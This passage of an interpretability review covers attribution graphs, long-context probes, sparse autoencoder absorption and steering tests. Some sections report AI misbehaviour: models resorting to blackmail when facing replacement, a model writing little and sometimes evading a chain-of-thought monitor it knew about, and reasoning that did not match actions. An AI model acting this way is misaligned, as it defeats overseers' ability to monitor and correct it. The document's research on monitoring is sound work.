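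Averaging can also reveal properties that no single word has. In one example, the researchers ran Qwen-2.5-7B on a chatbot's earlier reply, which wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn's averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The ordinary features included ones for digits and arithmetic, but none for the mistake.

A language model acting as judge found that the turn-level features gave a more complete description than the strongest ordinary features in 79.7% of comparisons. But the turn-level features lose detail. When the judge had to match a list of features to one of ten texts, it was right 73.9% of the time with turn-level features and 95.0% with ordinary ones.

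Der and colleagues also treated documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens as single turns, about 150 times longer than the average turn in training. For a research paper on drawing realistic grass in 3D scenes, the active features included computer graphics, academic writing and video game tips. They chose their two published examples from about 50 documents, so it's unclear how reliable such descriptions are. Averaging also loses information about where in the document each piece of content came from. An average may show that a contract concerns insurance, but not which clause creates an exception to another.

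Keeping the turns separate preserves some of that structure. The researchers built a graph for a 14-turn conversation in which the assistant first refused requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive text. Pruning reduced the graph from 10.4 million edges to about 110,000, which the researchers used to assemble a smaller diagram by hand. The diagram linked features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and then to one for repetitive text.

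This method comes closer than the others to showing how parts of a conversation combine, though only in terms of broad themes. The evidence that the links are real is also weaker for long conversations. Der and colleagues tested predicted effects on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, and the predictions were less accurate for longer conversations.

Another test used a prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions, followed by questions about individual paragraphs. All eight questions increased the relevant paragraph's share of the influence compared with a neutral request, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For a multiplication problem, the maths paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. Ordinary features gave similar results, so the main advantage of turn-level features here is a smaller graph.

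### Probes on a million tokens

For some purposes, it's enough to know that a text contains something, and a probe can detect this without tracing any computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or between large collections of code. Harmless test prompts made in a similar way averaged over 900,000 tokens.

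Some standard probes missed most long attacks. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. One that learns which tokens to give more weight missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones.

A probe that averages its scores over every token can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. In an invented example, 50 harmful tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 2, so the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is close to −1, and the probe misses the harmful tokens.

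One fix is to use the highest score anywhere in the text, but then any one of a million tokens can trigger a false alarm. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues got a better balance by averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average. Their probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

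Length alone is therefore not a serious obstacle for probes, at least when the whole harmful request is in one place. They do worse when the intent only becomes clear over several turns. The probe with ten-token windows missed 26.25% of these multi-turn attacks, compared with 8.58% of short ones, even though its training data included such conversations. The probe can detect a plan spread across a text only if the model has already combined the pieces somewhere in its activations, and the probe's score doesn't show which pieces the model used.

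## Can they follow complex code and long reasoning?

Even with unlimited memory, an attribution graph would explain only one output token at a time. That works for a question with a one-word answer, such as "Austin". A program or proof can run to thousands of tokens, and its correctness depends on how they fit together, so explaining one token may explain very little of the whole.

### A bug in a short function

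The following function, invented for illustration, should return the average of the last `k` numbers in a list, but it has a bug.

```python
def mean_of_last(values, k):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(values) - k, len(values) - 1):
        total += values[i]
    return total / k
```

In Python, `range` stops just before its second number, so this loop misses the last item. For the list 2, 4, 6 and `k` = 2, the function adds only the 4 and returns 2 instead of 5. Deleting the `- 1` fixes it.

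Suppose a language model wrote this function. A researcher could draw a graph for the minus sign in `- 1`, where the model could have closed the bracket instead. The graph might show that features for "position of the last item" made the minus sign more likely, since that position is `len(values) - 1`. This would suggest that the model had used a common expression in the wrong place.

The graph could not show that the minus sign is a mistake, because the same `- 1` would be right in a loop that includes its end point. It also wouldn't show why the model didn't account for how `range` works, since the graph leaves out inactive features and the relevant ones may have been inactive. The researcher could pick this token only after finding the bug some other way.

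Tracing every token would avoid that choice, but at two hours per graph, a program of 10,000 tokens would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The graphs also wouldn't explain the whole program. Each one takes the earlier tokens as given, including those the model wrote, so the graph for token 500 doesn't explain why the model wrote the first 499.

### Features for faulty code

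Researchers can look for a feature that indicates whether a whole program will work, instead of tracing tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) does this for Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt describes a task and includes three tests, and a program counts as correct if it passes all three. Tahimic and Cheng took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and searched all 26 layers for the features that best separated prompts that led to correct programs from those that didn't. Such a feature might predict that a program will fail, but it can't identify the faulty line.

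They report that the best error feature predicts failures reliably, with an F1 score of 0.821, while the best correctness feature scores only 0.504. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged programs that belong to the category) with recall (the share of the category that gets flagged). They conclude from this difference that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness.

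However, the model passes only 29.9% of the problems, so a rule that calls every program wrong is right about 70% of the time. The table compares each feature with a rule that always gives the same verdict. The rule's scores are calculated from that pass rate.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error feature | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Call every program wrong | 0.701 | 1 | 0.824 |
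| Correctness feature | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
| Call every program correct | 0.299 | 1 | 0.460 |

The error feature does no better than labeling every program incorrect. If the pass rate was the same in the test sample, the feature flagged about 982 of every 1,000 programs, including 292 of the 299 correct ones. The difference between the two features therefore mostly reflects how often the model fails. Both features do contain a little information, since each ranks a pair of one failing and one passing program correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

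Tahimic and Cheng also tried to improve the model's code by steering it. They added another feature's decoder vector, multiplied by 29, to the residual stream. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones, or about 28 repaired and 44 broken per 1,000 programs. They suggest steering only when the error feature predicts a failure, but that feature flags nearly every program, so this would protect very few correct ones.

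Removing the same direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. But the feature may have more to do with starting to write code than with getting it right. It mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks, and after the removal the model often produced comments or nothing at all instead of faulty code.

### Recovering a hidden state

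To follow a program, a model also has to track what changes as the program runs, such as the value of `total` in the loop above. It's hard to check whether a tool has found such a state inside a language model, because nobody knows what the model's real states are. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) avoids this problem by training small transformers on sequences from a process whose states are known. Despite the title, its method doesn't draw attribution graphs.

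The process is a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. At each step, it emits a symbol and then moves to another state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities that depend on the current state. From state 1, for example, it has a 70% chance of staying, a 20% chance of moving to state 2 and a 10% chance of moving to state 3. The transformer receives only the symbols. In the easy setting, three of the four states each have a symbol that they emit more than 70% of the time. In the hard setting, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time.

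The transformers had two layers, and all 15 of them learned to predict the next symbol almost as well as is mathematically possible. To look for the states, Abdullah X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a state, and counted how often one cluster followed another. This gives an estimate $\widehat{T}$ of the true table of transition probabilities $T$. The error is the average KL divergence between their rows:

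$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} D_{\text{KL}}\left(T_i \,\|\, \widehat{T}_i\right).$$

| Setting | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the easy setting, clustering the activations of untrained transformers worked almost as well as clustering those of trained ones, probably because the visible symbols already reveal so much about the states. Without this comparison, the easy setting would look like a clear success. Only the medium setting gives good evidence that training created some of the structure.

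In the hard setting, the method did no better than random states, even though the transformers still predicted well. This may be because the activations don't contain four separate states to find. Even an ideal observer who knows all the probabilities would name the current state correctly only 38% of the time in this setting, so a good model may estimate how likely each state is instead of settling on one.

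Interventions gave similar results. Abdullah X replaced an activation with one from another sequence and measured how much the prediction changed. In the easy setting, an activation from a different recovered state changed the prediction about 27 times as much as one from the same state (0.236 against 0.009). In the hard setting, the changes were only 0.003 and 0.001. Using a sparse autoencoder raised the error from 0.221 to 0.258 in the medium setting and from 0.360 to 0.416 in the hard one, but the autoencoder was small and trained only briefly.

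Code might be easier in one respect, because a program's text and inputs usually determine the value of every variable exactly. But even a short program can have far more than four states. The method also required knowing the number of states and which one was active at each step of the sample used for matching. A researcher studying a real program inside a language model would have to work out both.

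### How small these tasks are

Current models do programming work on a much larger scale than these experiments cover. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes software migrations that the company's engineers could not otherwise have completed, and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the model put into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, fails 70% of exercises that each need only a short function.

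People can check the correctness of much of this work without interpretability. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and tests catch many bugs far more reliably than the error feature in Gemma does. Internal evidence would be more useful for finding out what tests can't show, such as whether a model recognized a security flaw in its own code and left it there.

### Sentences instead of tokens

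Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as a chain of thought. Its sentences are a more natural unit than tokens, because a single sentence often contains a whole step, such as a plan or a correction. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each sentence matters for the final answer:

1. The researchers cut the reasoning off just before the sentence they want to study.
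2. They have the model continue from there many times, and keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning.
3. They compare the final answers with those from continuations that keep the original sentence.

In a made-up example, the model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 continuations with the original sentence and in 35 of 100 without it. The sentence raises the success rate by 45 percentage points, so the model probably took an important step there.

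One of the paper's examples asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three binary digits and each of the others needs four. The model initially heads towards 20, the result of counting four for every digit, but a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal and count from there leads it to the right answer. Across many problems, sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step tended to matter more than those that carry out a calculation.

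Removing a sentence doesn't always remove the idea, because the model may express it again later in other words. A follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), therefore resamples repeatedly until the idea stays out of the text. The paper also studies scenarios in which a model facing replacement may resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did, so a reader who took them as the reason for the blackmail would probably have been wrong.

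The same approach could help researchers choose which token to study in code. If a model rewrote the rest of the buggy function many times from different points, the share of versions that pass the tests would drop sharply once the text included the minus sign. A researcher could then draw a graph for that token without finding the bug first. This would be harder in a large program, where a fault may come from several decisions that are harmless on their own.

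Resampling shows where the reasoning changed direction, but not what the model computed at that point. It can only test steps that the model wrote down, and it takes a lot of compute, since 100 continuations for each of 200 sentences makes 20,000 in total.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in which researchers prevented the model from producing a chain of thought. Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that its time horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A time horizon is the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task takes a person.

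Astra's written reasoning also became less dependable as evidence. According to the news site Forkast, Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its chain of thought, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that this increase correlates with the ability to work without written reasoning. In one test, when the model was told that a monitor would read its chain of thought, it wrote disproportionately little and sometimes evaded the monitor as a result. The company found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text. Still, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", according to the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*.

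Anthropic had raised a similar concern about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists opaque reasoning among the capabilities relevant to that model's risks. A blog post on the model's system card, *claude mythos system card*, quotes Anthropic's warning about "substantially stronger single-forward-pass reasoning", which is reasoning done in one run through the layers to produce one token. The post also describes a test of whether the model would continue harmful actions already under way. When Mythos Preview continued, its visible reasoning didn't match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

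Attribution graphs should be well suited to reasoning that a model does before writing a single token, such as going from Dallas to Texas to Austin, because the whole computation leads to that token. But Ameisen and colleagues found that the graphs keep 80% of the explanation at each step, and at that rate a ten-step path would keep only 11%. Graphs of the same quality will therefore capture less of the reasoning in models that can take more steps before writing a token.

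Changes in design could make this worse. Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which passes activations through the same layers several times. A graph of such a model would need separate nodes for every pass. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's better control of its chain of thought does not come from this architecture, so a model without recurrence could be hard to monitor for the same reason.

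### A graph with 8,923 edges

If researchers did trace a long computation accurately, the result might still be too large for anyone to understand. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, report a circuit with 347 nodes and 8,923 edges in Llama-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The circuit covers one narrow task, adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37.

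Their method groups the features of an attribution graph into clusters, uses a second neural network to predict which clusters belong to the circuit, and then repeats the search inside those clusters. To check the result, the researchers compare the model's accuracy when only the circuit is active with the accuracy of the full model:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{accuracy of the circuit alone}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}.$$

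For Llama-70B, $\phi$ was 0.82, below the paper's own threshold of 0.9 for a sufficient circuit. The researchers report only this ratio, not the two accuracies behind it. It could mean that the full model gets 100% right and the circuit 82%, or that they get 10% and 8.2%.

The missing accuracies matter even more for WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers. If the full model scored 70%, guessing alone would give a $\phi$ of 0.71, compared with the reported 0.81 for Llama-7B.

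There are other reasons to doubt the circuit. It leaves out attention, which the model needs to bring together two numbers from different places in the prompt. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that 15 to 20% of the variance in the activations remains unexplained, and that they used the same kind of experiment to find the circuit and to validate it.

Their description of the circuit is also hard to make sense of. Earlier research on small transformers found that they do this kind of addition by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adding angles. At frequency $f$, the number $a$ has the angle $2\pi f a/113$. Full turns don't change the position on the circle, so numbers with the same remainder after division by 113 land in the same place. Uddin and colleagues report this structure at frequencies that correspond to divisors of 113. But 113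 is prime, so its only divisors are 1 and 113, and at frequency 113 every number has the same angle. The paper is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found the circuit for this task in a 70-billion-parameter model.

Even if the circuit were completely accurate, its size would be a problem. Each node has about 26 incoming edges on average. Spending one minute on each edge would take 149 hours, nearly four working weeks, and by the end few people would remember the first edges well enough to put them all together. Circuits for ordinary language were larger still. The circuit for Llama-7B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, had 734 nodes and 18,456 edges. Uddin and colleagues say that circuits of several hundred nodes may be too large for people to interpret.

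The clock explanation fits in a sentence, and someone who understands it can predict the answer for a new pair of numbers or the effect of shifting one of the angles. A person can't do this from a list of 8,923 edges, although a computer could use the list to make the same predictions. A person or an automated method would still have to find a short description of what the edges compute, and the process a model uses to write a large program may not have one.

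## Why are abstract and subtle concepts hard to isolate?

Describing a circuit briefly depends on having features at the level of detail a person needs. For example, someone explaining why a model refused a request might need a single "harmful request" feature. The dictionary may instead contain dozens of features for particular kinds of harm, or a general feature that stays inactive on some harmful requests. Both problems come largely from the sparsity penalty, which rewards a dictionary for using few features at a time, whether or not they match the concepts the model uses.

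### Features that are too narrow

In feature splitting, one general concept breaks into narrower features as the dictionary grows. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of punctuation. A small dictionary might have one feature for all punctuation marks, while a larger one might have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general.

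Suppose the model represents a comma as the sum of two directions, one for punctuation and one for whatever is particular to commas. A dictionary with a feature for each direction needs two active features to rebuild that sum. A "comma" feature that writes both directions at once needs only one. When the dictionary has room for such a feature for every punctuation mark, the general feature no longer saves anything, and training has no reason to keep it. (Some splitting may have a different cause, such as a model representing a quantity along a curve.)

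Ameisen and colleagues observed feature splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features got narrower as the cross-layer transcoder got larger.

Each narrow feature may still represent something real, such as one kind of context that calls for "during". But a researcher who wants to know how the model chooses that word has to study many features instead of one. A smaller transcoder would have more general features, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

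### Features with holes

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains but stops responding to some cases it should cover. Ameisen and colleagues mention a feature for US cities "except for New York and Los Angeles". The table shows how this could happen in a dictionary that has features for those two cities but not for Boise.

| City in the text | Active features without absorption | Active features with absorption |
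|---|---|---|
| Boise | "US city" | "US city" |
| New York | "US city" and "New York" | "New York" |
| Los Angeles | "US city" and "Los Angeles" | "Los Angeles" |

With absorption, the "New York" feature also adds the "US city" direction, so the reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active feature.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that the sparsity penalty favours this. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "US city" and $f_2$ the direction for "New York", both of length 1 and at right angles. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the general concept the narrow feature absorbs. The two features have encoder vectors $e$ and decoder vectors $d$:

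$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

When the text mentions New York, the model's activation is $f_1 + f_2$. The "US city" feature then has activation $1-\delta$ and the "New York" feature has activation 1, which gives the reconstruction

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

This is perfect for every value of $\delta$, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to avoid absorption. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of New York and $p_{10}$ the probability of any other US city, the average sum of the two activations is

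$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

The sum is smallest at $\delta = 1$, where "US city" does not activate on New York. In an invented example where New York makes up 2% of tokens and other US cities 8%, full absorption lowers the sum from 0.12 to 0.10. Some training methods also count the length of the decoder vector, which grows with $\delta$. Even then, absorption lowers the total for a mention of New York from 2 to about 1.41.

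The proof assumes that the narrow concept never appears without the general one. Chanin and colleagues also trained a small SAE on artificial data in which the narrow concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature's activation was 1.00 when the general concept appeared alone but 0.67 when both concepts were present, so even an imperfect hierarchy can produce a partial hole.

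In Gemma-2-2B, one feature seems to mean "starts with S" but doesn't activate on the word "short". A feature for "short" activates instead. Its decoder vector is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's is, but the "short" feature activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount in that direction. When researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

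Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. In an attribution graph, absorption could look like a shortcut from "New York" straight to "American", and a researcher might conclude that the model never used the general concept of a US city.

### Differences too small to keep

Subtle distinctions can also disappear into a general feature. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this lowers the training loss. They consider $k$ related concepts that are present at the same time. Each is the sum of a shared direction of length 1 and its own direction of length $\alpha$, so a small $\alpha$ means that the concepts are nearly alike. If the penalty for each active feature is $\lambda$, separate features cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single shared feature costs only $\lambda$ but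 leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared feature is cheaper when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The difference between two concepts disappears when the penalty reaches 0.5 if $\alpha = 0.5$, but a penalty of 0.02 is enough if $\alpha = 0.1$. Training therefore merges concepts more easily the more alike they are. If only one of the concepts is present, a specific feature incurs no more penalty than a shared one and leaves less error, which again favours splitting.

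The formula compares only two extreme dictionaries, and a real dictionary can mix general and specific features. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data, the switch occurred near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

### Grouping features by hand

Researchers usually deal with split features by grouping them into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by the texts they respond to, the outputs they promote, or their connections in the graph, depending on the claim they wanted to examine. The groups can be loose. In a graph about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the group for Jordan includes a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name.

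Ameisen and colleagues say that grouping features under one label is slow and probably loses information. For example, if three features respond to different kinds of harm, a single "harmful request" box hides which kind the model detected. Grouping also makes prompts hard to compare, because different features from the same group may be active on each one, and the "harmful request" boxes in two graphs may have no features in common.

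Grouping helps even less with absorption. To repair the "US city" feature, a researcher would have to know that the "New York" feature also represents "US city", but the texts that activate "New York" don't show this.

### Dictionaries with several levels

Another option is to train a dictionary that keeps general and specific features side by side. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, do this with several dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features in which the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

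$$L = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2.$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. (The full loss also has a small auxiliary term.) Suppose "US city" is among the first 2,048 features and "New York" is not. If "US city" did not activate on New York, the smallest dictionary would have no feature to represent the city, and its error would rise. Training therefore discourages such gaps in the general feature.

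Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK, a standard SAE that fixes the average number of active features. Both averaged 40 active features per token in Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested design took about 50% longer to train. The absorption and splitting results are strong, but they come from tests of which letter a word starts with. *Tree SAE* (2026), which describes a newer hierarchical dictionary, uses the same kind of test. First letters are convenient to test because everyone agrees on the right answer, but good results on them may not carry over to a concept like manipulation.

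Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains for Matryoshka SAEs on two broader tests, which check whether removing a few features removes one concept and leaves others alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that both tests can give an SAE worse scores the longer it trains, and recommended against using them to evaluate SAEs. This leaves less evidence that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better in general. The paper didn't cover the absorption test.

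The small inner dictionaries also cause what *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls hedging. When a dictionary has no room for two related concepts, it tends to mix part of one into the feature for the other. The paper shows that hedging is worse in Matryoshka SAEs than in ordinary ones, so they reduce one distortion but increase another. Giving the levels different weights in the loss improved the balance, but both problems remained.

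A meta-SAE is a second SAE, trained on the decoder vectors of an existing one to find parts that many features share. In an example that Chanin and colleagues cite, a meta-SAE split an "Einstein" feature into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The same approach might show that "New York" contains "US city". Chanin and colleagues hoped that meta-SAEs would reduce absorption, but they didn't test this.

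### Labels that fit the examples

Even a feature at the right level can mislead researchers if they mislabel it. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, mistook the 6-plus-9 feature for one about sums ending in 5. Suppose its example texts include 36 + 59 = 95 and 16 + 29 = 45. Both labels fit these examples, and researchers could only distinguish them with a sum like 32 + 43 = 75, which ends in 5 but doesn't add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues also found it hard to tell whether a feature responded to only a few numbers or just seemed to because those numbers were common in the example texts.

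Researchers could correct their labels for addition features by running all 100 × 100 sums and checking when each feature was active. No such table of inputs exists for refusal, intent or deception. A feature that activates on stories about liars could represent deception, dishonest characters, suspicion or a style of fiction. To separate these, researchers have to think of texts that contain some of them but not others, such as an honest character under suspicion or a sincere-sounding message that is false, and they cannot list all such texts.

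Absorption makes this worse for safety work. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" doesn't activate on deceptive flattery because a separate "flattery" feature has absorbed that case. A monitor that watches the "deception" feature would miss a model that misleads people by flattering them, even though the feature's strongest examples would all look right. Examples show when a feature is active, so they can reveal that a label is too broad, but they don't show cases where the feature should have been active and wasn't.

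A high automatic interpretability score does not guarantee that a feature is one of the model's own concepts. In a common scoring method, one language model writes a label for the feature from example texts, and another uses the label to predict where the feature will be active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a score of 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.87 for SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

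### Tests against simpler tools

If SAE features isolate concepts well, they should help people detect those concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in requests. A probe trained directly on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request that weren't in its training data. A single SAE feature did much worse. Probes that combined about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of request but were clearly worse on new ones. The team cut back its research on SAEs, partly because of this result.

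SAEs might help when labelled examples are scarce, because a probe trained on SAE features has a few active features to work with instead of thousands of raw numbers. In a two-week research sprint, Subhash and Josh found that SAE probes beat the baselines only 27% of the time across datasets and training sizes.

To train a probe, someone has to choose a concept and collect examples of it, while an SAE can find concepts nobody chose in advance. That advantage matters little for a concept people can already define, such as a request for help with a cyberattack.

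Steering tests whether adjusting a feature changes what the model writes. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, compared ways of making two Gemma models include a chosen concept in their answers. Prompting worked best, with fine-tuning close behind. SAEs did worse than both. They also did poorly at detecting concepts, where simple statistical methods did best.

The benchmark has a language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency ($F$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for including the concept ($C$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

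$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/F + 1/I + 1/C}.$$

A zero on any of the three scores makes the overall score zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives two examples from Gemma-2-9B. With an "alcohol" feature switched on, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. This response scored 1 for fluency and 2 on the other two, for an overall score of 1.5. With a "China" feature switched on, the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama by recommending sights in Beijing, and scored zero.

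Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark understated the performance of SAEs, largely because the features had poor labels, which language models had written from example texts. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users tag with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features whose activity matched a tag, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas the original benchmark had used one strength for all.

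On several forums, the SAE features then steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The features still did worse than prompting, although the paper's subtitle says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The same approach also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

The result supports the view that bad labels hide useful features. But Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features that had the clearest matches, so they showed that some features steer well, not that a dictionary has a good feature for every concept a researcher might choose. Their tags were also mostly concrete topics. Tags for a concept like manipulation are harder to find than tags for a topic like baseball, because few people tag their own posts as manipulative.

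### When several features make up one concept

If no single feature matches a concept, researchers can try to work with a combination. That is easiest when the features' effects simply add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this by taking the 16 most active features on a prompt, removing random subsets of them, and measuring how the model's behaviour changed. They then fitted a formula for the response $g(S)$ when a set $S$ of features remains:

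$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}}\theta_{ij}.$$

The first sum adds the features' individual effects, and the second adds a correction for each pair. If two features each raise a score by 1 on their own but by 3 together, their pair correction is 1.

For six fairly simple behaviours in three models, such as copying a word or making a verb agree with its subject, the effects of individual features were nearly enough to rank new combinations of features correctly. The average correlation was 0.978, and including the effects of pairs raised it to 0.996. The SAE features also did better than arbitrary directions in the same part of activation space. In one test on Mistral-7B, individual effects left 2.2% of the variation unexplained with SAE features, compared with 12.0% with arbitrary directions. This is good evidence that the features are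 useful units, even if their boundaries don't match human concepts.

The effects added up much less well when the researchers steered with combinations of features on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Individual effects gave a rank correlation of only 0.587, and including pairs of features raised it to 0.779. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, which is manageable, but the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages about 235 active features per token, which form more than 27,000 pairs.

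### Tracing a concept instead of a word

Abstract concepts are also hard to trace because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may continue with a harmless word such as "removed". An ordinary attribution graph shows how the model produced that word, but not how it recognised that the message was toxic.

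Their method, concept-targeted attribution, starts from a probe instead of an output token. If $\theta$ is the direction that a trained probe uses for toxicity and $x$ is the residual stream at some layer, the graph traces which features contributed to the score

$$S = \theta^{\top}x.$$

The researchers drew an ordinary graph and a probe's graph for the same prompts, then removed the features that appeared in only one of them. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the ordinary graph changed the next token every time and left the score at 101.8. The ordinary graph had therefore missed features that mattered a great deal for recognising toxicity.

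Truthfulness was harder to isolate. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of cases. Removing the features the two graphs shared lowered it to 2.9 and changed the next token in 67% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features had almost no effect on the score. Palit and colleagues suggest that checking facts relies on more widely distributed computation, some of which the model also uses to choose its next word.

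The method removes the need to find a single feature for the concept, but its graphs still consist of transcoder features, which can split, miss some cases they should cover, or carry the wrong labels. The graphs also explain only what the probe detects. For instance, if the toxic training examples contain more insults than the harmless ones, the probe may partly detect insults, and the graph will then trace how the model recognises them.

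## Which representations do not divide into separate features?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders assume that an activation is a sum of a few separate directions, each present to some degree:

$$x \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0.$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active features, $v_i$ is a feature's direction and $a_i$ is how strongly it is active. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides this assumption into two parts, that every concept lies along a single line and that each activation contains only a few concepts. Models arrange some concepts in circles or curves, which conflicts with the first part. Other signals are present in a large share of all tokens, which conflicts with the second. Another problem would remain even with a perfect dictionary, because many connections between its features serve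 no purpose.

### Days of the week in a circle

Engels and colleagues looked for groups of SAE features with similar decoder vectors in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and plotted what each group reconstructs. One plot showed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another showed the months arranged the same way.

If Monday is day 0, day $d$ has the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right).$$

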